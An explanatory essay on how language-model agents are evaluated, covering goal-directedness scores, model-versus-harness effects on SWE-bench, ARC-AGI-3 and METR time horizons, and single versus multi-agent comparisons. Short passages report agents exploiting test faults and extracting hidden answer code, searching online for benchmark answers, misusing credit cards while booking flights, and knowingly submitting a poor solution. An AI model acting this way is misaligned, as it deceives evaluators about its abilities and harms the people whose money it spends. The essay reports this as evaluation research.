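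Even so, the theorem can't be applied directly to the Lisbon agent, because travel conditions change over time and nobody has established a minimum success rate for any language-model agent across all goals of a given length. Richens and colleagues stress that the theorem proves only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A table listing the best action for every goal and history would contain a world model in this sense, but an agent that looked up its actions in the table would not be planning.

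### Skill and effort

An agent can also have the knowledge and skills to reach a goal and fail to use them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. This is narrower than simply succeeding, since a weak agent may be doing its best. They measure it as

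GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀),

where *R* is the agent's average result, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the result the agent would get if it fully used its abilities. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. If random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's full abilities would give 17 cm and it actually builds 16.5 cm, its score is 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues estimated *R*\* by testing each necessary skill separately. In one task, the model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were typically off by about 10 percent. All eight models, which dated from early 2025 or before, took fewer measurements per block than when measuring was their only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then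 measured each one only once. No model showed full goal-directedness on the tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Telling the models to "really go for it" helped only a little.

Other tests come closer to measuring whether a model keeps to its goal when circumstances change. In one, the environment replaced each action with a random one 20 percent of the time and sometimes inserted a Wikipedia passage as a distraction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still did about as well as expected from their separate skills. In another, a tower collapsed while the model was building it, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, models more willing to rebuild had also scored higher on the main tasks, which suggests that the tests measure a fairly stable trait.

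All these tasks used blocks, and Everitt and colleagues could not test reasoning models systematically because those models often invented the environment's replies. Developers may also have trained the models to finish quickly, so a model that measured each block only once might have been pursuing a different goal. The scores are too old to be strong evidence about today's agents, but when an agent fails, it still matters whether it lacked skill or effort.

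In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, cross a grid with walls one step at a time to reach a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a particular layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of attempts, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suspect the model had learned from its training text that keys are worth collecting in games. This looks like a familiar routine interfering with the model's pursuit of the goal, although it still reached the goal 99 percent of the time.

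Arghal and colleagues also trained small networks to read a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. The map was blurry but usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, about 82 percent of the model's moves were the best ones according to this map, and about 87 percent were the best ones on the real grid, so the map doesn't explain the model's behaviour any better than the grid does. They think this may be because they reduced a blurry map to single positions.

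The model's activity also contained some information about future moves. Before the model began its written reasoning, a small network correctly predicted all five of the model's next moves 7 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing. After the reasoning, the next move was easier to predict, but longer sequences were harder.

Arghal and colleagues then tried to change the model's moves by altering its internal activity, as Lindsey and colleagues had changed a rhyme. When they changed a single layer at the points where they had read the map, it had no effect. The model's choices shifted only when they changed every layer at once, either where the prompt described the grid or just before the model gave its move. They found a map and the outline of a plan, but could not show that the model used either to decide where to go.

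## Whether the gains come from the model or from the program around it

An agent may improve because of its model, the program around it (the harness), or both, and the cause affects what can count as new. If replacing only the model makes an agent do far better, the model is new but the agent architecture is not. People who credit the architecture have a stronger case when the same model does far better in a different harness, but they still have to show that the harness does something older agents didn't do.

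### The two-way test

To separate the effect of the model from that of the program around it (the harness), researchers can run an older and a newer model on the same tasks, each in both a simple and an elaborate harness. The success rates in this table are invented.

| | Simple harness | Elaborate harness |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 30% |
| Newer model | 50% | 75% |

In the simple harness, the newer model adds 30 points. With the older model, the elaborate harness adds 10. If the two changes worked independently, making both would add 40 points and give a score of 60. The actual score is 75, and the other 15 points are an interaction between model and harness:

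(75 − 50) − (30 − 20) = 15.

The newer model benefits more from the elaborate harness, perhaps because it can use a tool that the older one couldn't use properly. Those 15 points depend on both the model and the harness, so they can't be credited to either alone. A company selling the harness could truthfully advertise a gain of 25 points (from 50 to 75), and the model's developer could advertise 45 (from 30 to 75). These gains add up to 70 points, but the total improvement was only 55, because both claims include the same 15 points.

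An interaction can also be negative, if the newer model no longer needs the help that the harness provides. Its size also depends on whether success rates are compared as differences or as ratios. In this table, the newer model multiplies the success rate by 2.5 in both harnesses, so comparing ratios would show no interaction.

### Newer models in the same harness

The simplest harness in common use for testing is mini-SWE-agent, about a hundred lines of Python written by the researchers who built SWE-bench, a test made from real bugs in open-source software. The model's only tool is the command line, and it runs commands in a plain agent loop until it submits its fix. The same group's earlier harness, SWE-agent, had special commands for viewing and editing files, but the group later found that stronger models mostly didn't need them.

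On the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE-agent solved about 22 percent with GPT-4o, 53 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 74 percent with Claude Opus 4.5. This harness is so simple that its architecture can hardly explain the difference. However, the problems are public, so the newer models may have been trained on some of the solutions.

ARC-AGI-3 guards against this by keeping most of its problems private. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describes it as a set of small turn-based games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. It has to work out the rules and how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or recognizable objects, so knowing about airports and coaches doesn't help. The foundation considered including a game only if at least two members of the public had finished it at the first attempt.

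An agent's score for a level is (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap, where *h* is the number of actions a typical successful player needs and *a* is the number the agent needs. An agent that takes 20 actions where people take 10 therefore scores 25 percent. Later levels count for more in the total score. Quite different performances can produce similar totals. An agent that finished every level with 26 percent more actions than people would score 63 percent, and one that matched people on the first four of five levels but failed the last would score 67 percent.

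The standard harness gives the model a five-sentence prompt and no tools. In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8 percent, and in July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent in November. The models' developers had not seen the games used for these scores.

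Most of that rise must come from the models. It may not all reflect general ability, because developers can generate large numbers of similar games and train on them. The foundation suspects something similar happened with its two earlier tests, because Gemini 3 used their colour numbering in its reasoning although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. But the private games were deliberately made different from the public ones, which makes such training less useful.

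One of GPT-6 Astra's advantages was the way it took notes. The standard harness carries the model's replies forward from turn to turn, and Astra used them to record the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the moves it still had to make. It wrote these notes in a compact notation that it invented for each game, whereas in a classical agent a programmer would have designed the format for storing beliefs.

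### METR's time horizons

METR measures models by the length of the software tasks they can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying experts to do it. They then run an agent on each task several times and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the task's length. In its usual form, the curve is

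*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *β* sets how steeply success falls, and *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. With a horizon of two hours and *β* equal to 1, an agent would succeed at 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour ones.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works on it. It also averages over uneven abilities. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

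Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The true figure for Claude Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that were too hard for the model. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

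Cheating has made the figures even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had run in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

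Everyday work is also less tidy than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and can be scored by a program. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) compares such time-horizon estimates with records of AI use inside two companies. After an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, models reached an 80 percent success rate only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The long time horizons are therefore poor predictors of how much of a job an agent can take over, but they can still show whether a newer model does better than an older one under the same conditions.

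METR (2026) published a two-way table of this kind with real results. When it moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. The horizons are in minutes.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
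| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 4.5 makes the horizon 31 times longer in Vivaria and 45 times longer in Inspect. Moving a model between the two setups never changes its horizon by much more than a factor of 1.5. There is some sign that the setup's effect depends on the model, since GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria and the other three models did not. Both setups ran fairly plain, general-purpose harnesses, so the table doesn't show what a much better harness would add.

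### METR's harnesses against Claude Code and Codex

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique of METR's time horizons, attributes much of the improvement in programming agents between April and December 2025 to the harnesses Claude Code and Codex. It argues that METR misses this contribution because METR tests models in a harness that is almost certainly worse.

In February 2026, METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own two harnesses, ReAct and Triframe (METR, 2026). ReAct is a plain agent loop. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals so that the harness can carry out the best one. Codex is a loop much like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code can also start additional agents to search the code or plan the next steps. Both products have much longer instructions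 than METR's harnesses, and each developer has optimized its product for its own models.

METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex over ReAct and Triframe. It repeatedly resampled its results to see how often the ranking would hold. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, about what chance would produce. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 percent. Raising Claude Code's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon.

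The transcripts suggest why the extra features didn't help. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its run by offering further help, though no user was present. In one run in Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, discovered at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. It followed its to-do list too faithfully, even though such a list doesn't bind a model the way an intention binds a BDI agent.

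The critics could still be right about everyday programming. People normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively and correct them along the way, whereas METR's agents worked alone. METR's test therefore wouldn't measure the benefit of a harness that makes it easier for a programmer to notice a mistake.

### Keeping the model's reasoning between moves

The harness matters much more on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see only its earlier moves and its brief notes on them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

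OpenAI changed two settings to keep the reasoning and to summarize a long history instead of cutting it off. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 percent on the public games, up from 13.3 percent, and produced about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra on private games with and without these changes.

| Model and games | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
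| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, private games | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The rows use different games, so this isn't a proper two-way test, but a rough comparison is possible because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the private games in the standard harness. The public games are easier, so in the adapted harness it would probably have scored lower on the private games than its 38 percent on the public ones. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra therefore adds about 55 points in the standard harness and probably more than 60 in the adapted one. Switching from the standard harness to the adapted one adds 36 points for Astra on the private games and 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ones. The model matters more in this comparison, but the harness also has a large effect, which might have been larger for Astra if its score had not been so close to the maximum.

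The effect of reasoning before each move also depends on the harness. Across reasoning effort levels, Astra's score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent in the standard harness but only from 96.7 to 99.9 percent in the adapted one. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored higher in the adapted harness than at maximum effort in the standard one.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent in the adapted harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 in the standard one. That comparison credits the new model with the effect of the change in harness as well as the change in model. GPT-6.2 Astra later became the first model to score 100 percent, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported. That score also came from an adapted harness. In the standard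 harness, the same model scored the 70.3 percent mentioned earlier.

These results count against the strongest version of the view that only the model matters, which holds that a better harness should help only a little. But the adapted harness contains no planner, no knowledge of the games and no second agent. It lets the model keep what it has already worked out, a function that Soar's working memory served in the 1980s. One could equally describe the standard harness as a handicap. ARC Prize defends it as a common, minimal test that a future general intelligence ought to pass, and now publishes both scores. The same harness may not suit every model equally well, and The Decoder describes a dispute over whether the standard setup used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features available for Claude.

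### Harnesses built for the test

A harness can also contain its designer's knowledge of the task. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried them on the others. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent with the standard harness and 97.1 percent with one from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0 percent with both. The foundation has also released a program that gets 100 percent on every public game by replaying the moves of human players, which is an extreme case of a plan library.

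NVIDIA credits a harness called AVO with raising Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 percent. The 100 percent was on the public games, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure the harness's effect alone. The result does show that an agent built around that model can finish those games very efficiently.

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* is a better-controlled experiment. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple programming agent and improved its harness while the model's weights stayed fixed. In each round, their system chose an agent from an archive, showed the model a record of that agent's failures, and had the model rewrite the agent's code. It tested the new version on programming tasks and added it to the archive if it still worked.

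After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a sample of SWE-bench problems, up from 20 percent at the start. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The changes included better tools for editing files and a step that compared several attempted solutions. The improved harness also helped other models, so the gains did not come only from working around one model's weaknesses.

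That is strong evidence that a harness can add a lot to a fixed model. But mini-SWE-agent later reached 74 percent with Claude Opus 4.5 and almost no harness. The samples of problems were not identical, but the comparison suggests that a newer model can make much of an elaborate harness unnecessary. The model in the *Darwin Gödel Machine* also wrote the harness improvements itself, so even that gain depended on how well the model could program.

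### Models trained inside a harness

The two-way test depends on being able to change the model and leave the harness alone, which is doubtful now that developers train models in particular harnesses. OpenAI says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept and long histories summarized, as they run in ChatGPT and Codex. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness therefore put GPT-5.6 Sol in conditions it hadn't been trained for. Some of the 25 points it gained in the adapted harness may be due to that mismatch, and a model trained to rely on its notes might have gained less.

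METR's preliminary results support the same conclusion. Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so neither harness was better for both models.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tries to address this by comparing models, harnesses and benchmarks together. The researchers ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. Greater reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. By reading the agents' records, they also found problems that success rates alone would not have revealed. Some agents had searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and others had misused credit cards while booking flights.

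In a later test, the same group used CORE-Bench, where agents must reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent in the group's own harness and 78 percent in Claude Code. Other Claude models gained less, and the researchers suggested that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code. If so, part of the 36-point gain comes from training, and a test that changes only the harness can't separate that part from the harness's own contribution. METR got a different result with the same model and product, which shows how much the harness's effect depends on the tasks.

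Ideas also move from harnesses into models, as chain-of-thought reasoning did, and the ARC Prize Foundation expects the most general ones to keep doing so. Gains from step-by-step reasoning could therefore have counted toward the harness in a 2024 experiment but would count toward the model in the same experiment today.

Some models now also build part of the harness themselves. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, an advanced harness that let it run its own code, Astra wrote tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat, for predicting the guards' patrols, and for checking its predictions against what happened. A search program like the route finder would have been the central part of a classical planner. PRO-LONG's designers supplied only the means to write and run it, so it would be misleading to credit them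 with it.

For someone who wants work done, it makes little difference whether the gains come from the model or from the program around it. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests the whole agent by giving it real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video and game design, and having people judge whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded at 2.5 percent of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

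This is good evidence of a new capability, since few agents of any earlier design could have attempted such a mixture of work. It is much weaker evidence about the cause, because both the models and the harnesses had changed in the meantime. Separating their contributions to the gain of nearly 39 points would require running the 2025 model in the 2026 harness and the 2026 model in the 2025 harness. Even that might not separate them fully, because each model might do best in the harness its developers had trained it to use.

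## Controlled comparisons of one agent with several

Adding agents changes the harness, but it usually also increases the number of times the model runs. If five agents do better than one, teamwork may be the reason, or one agent with five times the computation might have done just as well. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) cites a result from Anthropic in which a team led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2 percent better than a single Claude Opus 4 on an internal test of research tasks. Anthropic also reported that such teams use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The result is good evidence that the team works, but it provides little evidence of whether teamwork or extra computation caused the improvement.

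### What a fair comparison has to match

A fair comparison gives the single agent and the team the same tools, prompts and computing budget. If only the team can search the web, it will probably do better on factual questions even if its members never help one another. If only the team is told to check every figure, that instruction may explain its gain. Budgets are harder to match because they can be measured in calls, money or time. Five agents working at once may finish sooner than one agent that makes the same number of calls at the same cost.

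One model can also answer the same question several times, and the harness can pick the most common answer. If each answer to a yes-or-no question has a 70 percent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the majority of five answers is right about 84 percent of the time. The copies don't read each other's answers, so this gain comes from averaging, not coordination. It disappears if all the copies make the same mistake, which is a real risk. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of code the same name.

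*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) uses results from Choi and colleagues (2025) to show how much voting matters. Choi and colleagues studied debate, in which agents read one another's answers and revise their own. On average across 14 combinations of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time, and a debate among five agents was right 71.5 percent of the time. But a simple vote on the answers those five agents gave before the debate was right 74.7 percent of the time.

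Even that vote was cheaper than the debate. Suppose *K* agents debate for *T* rounds and read one another's latest answers in each round after the first. The debate then costs as much as

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

separate answers, where *r* is the answer's share of the combined length of question and answer. For five agents, two rounds, and questions as long as their answers, this comes to 10 + 10 = 20. A debate among five agents should therefore face a vote among 20.

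A comparison between a single agent and a team can be useful even if their budgets don't match exactly. If the single agent does at least as well with no more resources, the comparison shows no benefit from coordination. A team's win counts only if the single agent had at least as many resources. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies in this way. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten one quick answer from a single model, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared when the model could answer several times. Against baselines that could answer several times or had a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. Several of the nine studies concern debate, where agents mostly answer questions, so agents that search, book and edit need to be tested separately.

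### Five arrangements on six tests

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Google and MIT compared single agents with groups of agents in a controlled test. (They are not the team behind the societies-of-thought study.) The April 2026 version covers 260 configurations that combine nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five arrangements of agents and six sets of tasks.

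The simplest arrangement is a single agent in one loop. In an independent team, several agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without voting on them or comparing them. A centralized team has an orchestrator that hands out work and checks what comes back. In a decentralized team, all agents exchange messages over several rounds until they reach a consensus. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also allows some direct messages between the other agents. Every arrangement had the same tools and task prompts, and the single agent could take more steps to make up for working alone.

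The table gives average success rates, in percent.

| Test | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35 | 63 (centralized) | 55 (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on websites) | 32 | 35 (decentralized) | 21 (independent) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63 | 66 (decentralized) | 56 (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52 | 51 (hybrid) | 44 (independent) |
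| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34 | 35 (independent) | 28 (centralized) |
| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 57 | 35 (hybrid) | 17 (independent) |

The centralized team scored 80.8 percent higher than the single agent on financial analysis, and the independent team scored 70 percent lower on PlanCraft. Across all tests and team types, the average change from the single agent's score was −0.3 percent. The small differences on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench mean little on their own, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

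Financial analysis suits a team of agents because its parts are largely separate. For a question about a merger, one agent read the news and regulatory decisions, another searched company filings, and a third looked at the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent that went through the same sources in sequence ran out of steps before it had examined any of them in depth.

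Kim and colleagues matched the number of steps and the tokens used for reasoning, but total token use still differed. Single agents achieved 67.7 successes per thousand tokens on the paper's measure and centralized teams only 21.5, although their average success rates were almost the same, so the teams must have used about three times as many tokens in total. This makes the losses on PlanCraft more convincing, since the single agents did better with fewer tokens. The gain on financial analysis is less certain, because a single agent with three times the tokens might have closed part of the gap.

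### Why dividing a budget harms sequential work

To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had real work to do. The others still used tokens on instructions and reports.

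A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns per task, compared with 27.7 for a centralized team and 44.3 for a hybrid team. At the study's average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, a single agent has about 670 tokens for each turn, a centralized team about 170 and a hybrid team about 110. When every step depends on the one before, a team can't make up for having fewer tokens per turn by working in parallel.

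Messages also lose information. Suppose one agent books the traveller's flight to Porto and reports that it lands "this evening". The agent booking the coach to Lisbon doesn't know that the landing time is 9:30, so it may choose a coach that leaves at 9. A single agent would still have the exact time in its context. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express this with a standard result from information theory. If *Y* is the right answer, *C* the full context and *M* a message written from that context, then

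*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can't reveal more about the answer than the context it came from.

This inequality applies to an ideal reader, but real models overlook things in long or cluttered contexts, so Tran and Kiela expected teams to catch up when a single agent uses its context poorly. They tested the ordinary case with questions that require several linked facts, using four models and five kinds of team. With 500 thinking tokens per question, single agents averaged 39.0 percent, debating teams 38.0, and teams that worked in sequence 37.6. The differences are small, but the teams showed no advantage that would justify their extra complexity. Teams did better than single agents at 100 tokens, but that was too few for useful reasoning in either arrangement. Tran and Kiela also warn that Gemini's budget setting did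 not accurately control how much it thought, which could make teams look better than they were.

### The 45 percent threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to predict success rates from the model's strength, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score, and several measures of coordination. On configurations left out of the fitting, the equation explained about 37 percent of the variation (a cross-validated *R*² of 0.373), and it correctly predicted the best arrangement 87 percent of the time. An equation with only the model's strength and the numbers of tools and agents had an *R*² of 0.360, so the coordination measures did little to improve predictions of success rates.

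The fading benefit comes from two terms in the equation. Adding agents has an effect of roughly

0.040 − 0.236*P*,

where *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45 percent. Above that level, additional agents tend to make things worse, because they cost as much as before and have fewer failures to correct. The rule held in 94 percent of 16 combinations of model and test on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

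The exact threshold deserves little weight. The confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could put the threshold anywhere from a third of a standard deviation below the average to two-thirds above it. Kim and colleagues call the fading benefit their most robust finding, but its term is only suggestive under their stricter statistical checks. The term that passes the strictest check is the single agent's score by itself, which has a positive effect, meaning that tasks that are easy for one agent are generally easy for teams too. The table also contains exceptions to the fading benefit, such as a decentralized team's gain on Workbench, where single agents already scored 63 percent. PlanCraft is both highly sequential and relatively easy for a single agent, so its results can't show which of the two caused the losses.

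In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal scaling principle. That description is fair. Other researchers have also found that the advantage of teams shrinks as models improve, so the general pattern is more believable than the exact threshold.

The study's figures for error amplification, 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones, estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in records of the agents' runs. They don't measure how much more often teams fail. Independent teams failed at 63 percent of tasks on average and single agents at 53 percent, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often. An orchestrator that checks results before combining them seems to catch mistakes. But after allowing for the other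 measures of coordination, Kim and colleagues found no significant overall effect of error amplification on success.

### How much time a team can save

Teams may still be worth having if they are faster. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, compare agent teams with groups of computers that share a job, which engineers have studied for decades. They use Amdahl's law, which gives the greatest possible speedup as

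*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*),

where *s* is the number of workers and *p* is the share of the work that they can do at the same time.

Suppose one agent finishes a job in ten hours, and nine hours of that work can be divided among several agents. Five agents need one hour for the indivisible part and 9/5 = 1.8 hours for the rest, so they finish in 2.8 hours, about 3.6 times as fast. A hundred agents would be 9.2 times as fast, and no number of agents could be more than 10 times as fast. If only five of the ten hours can be divided, five agents need six hours and are 1.7 times as fast, and no number of agents could be more than twice as fast.

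Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the law with teams of up to five agents on programming jobs of 20 smaller tasks each, varying how many of the tasks depended on others. When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, teams gained most on highly parallel jobs and almost nothing on highly serial ones, as the law predicts. The median speedup was 1.36. When the agents had to divide up the work themselves, the median speedup was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent.

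The self-organizing teams lost time to messages and conflicts. Two agents would edit the same file at once, or one would start a function before another had written the code it depended on. The median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 when the tasks were assigned in advance. However, self-organizing teams coped better with slow members, because a faster agent could take over unfinished work. On serial jobs, teams with assigned tasks used 5.8 times as many tokens on average as a single agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

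Amdahl's law doesn't cover whether a team can do a job that one agent can't. Finishing in a third of the time is useful, but it doesn't make a team more general than its members.

### Comparisons that favour teams

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, presented at the student workshop of ACL, a computational linguistics conference. They gave the open 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro test. When the model answered each question once, with step-by-step reasoning, it got 64.3 percent right. With up to about 20 times as much computing, its best scores were 68.7 percent with voting, 70.0 with debate and 71.4 with mixture-of-agents. In mixture-of-agents, several copies of the model answer, further copies read all the answers and write new ones,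 and one copy writes the final answer.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used the same test with an open model and found that debate scored 1.5 points lower than voting with the same number of tokens, and that mixture-of-agents did not beat voting either. The results may conflict partly because Wunderlich and colleagues matched estimated computing time instead of tokens. Chance may also play a part, since with 1,000 questions each score has a margin of error of nearly 3 points. The researchers could also vary two settings for each kind of team but only one for voting, which gave the teams more chances to get a high score by luck.

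The strength of the model probably matters too. Llama 3.1 came out before models learned long reasoning through reinforcement learning, so a second look at a question may have helped it more than it would help the reasoning models that Tran and Kiela tested. But extra thinking can't be the whole explanation. Llama did worse when it repeatedly revised a single answer than when it answered only once, so reading several different answers seems to have helped.

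In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a team of small models can replace a large one. They built the team from Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters. An orchestrator gave work to a web searcher, a programmer and a file reader. The table compares the team with single agents that had the same kinds of tools. The single agents and the orchestrator had thinking turned on. Scores are in percent.

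| Test | One 8B agent | 8B team | One 32B agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (tasks with tools) | 21.8 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 40.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 45.5 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| MuSiQue (linked facts) | 13.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 |

The small team clearly beat the larger model only in mathematics. On GAIA, the 8B model scored 4.8 percent without tools or thinking, and adding them accounts for nearly all of the rise to 23.0. The large gains on AIME and GPQA may not come from teamwork either, because the team also had a structured memory that kept a short summary of progress, while the single agents reread their whole history at every turn. That fits Tran and Kiela's exception for agents that use their context poorly. Testing a single 8B agent with the same memory would show how much of the gain came from delegation.

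Żywot and colleagues found that the size of the other agents hardly mattered on GAIA once the orchestrator had thinking enabled. With other agents of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, the system scored 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6 percent. Kim and colleagues found the opposite on BrowseComp-Plus, where strong agents under a weak orchestrator did better than weak agents under a strong one. The results probably differ because the orchestrators delegated different work. A small model can easily run one search, but it has more difficulty investigating a question across many websites.

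Teams also do well at operating computers through their screens. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh and Salakhutdinov, 2026) describes teams in which a manager breaks a job into subtasks, records which ones depend on others, and runs the independent ones in parallel. These teams beat strong single agents by 3.4 to 25.5 percent and finished long web tasks about 1.5 times as fast. Like financial research, web tasks often have parts that agents can do separately.

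### Anthropic's swarms

Anthropic's August 2026 experiments used larger groups. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent judged whether each flaw was real and new. With Claude Mythos Preview, this group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working independently, each on an assigned section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million.

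Within each project's core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in flaws found per token. The group's apparent threefold lead overall is not a fair comparison, because the independent agents were told to concentrate on the core while the group could look anywhere. About half of the group's finds were outside the core. The group's members did build tools and specialize in particular kinds of flaw, and the two methods had only 12 finds in common. A fairer test would let the independent agents choose where to look.

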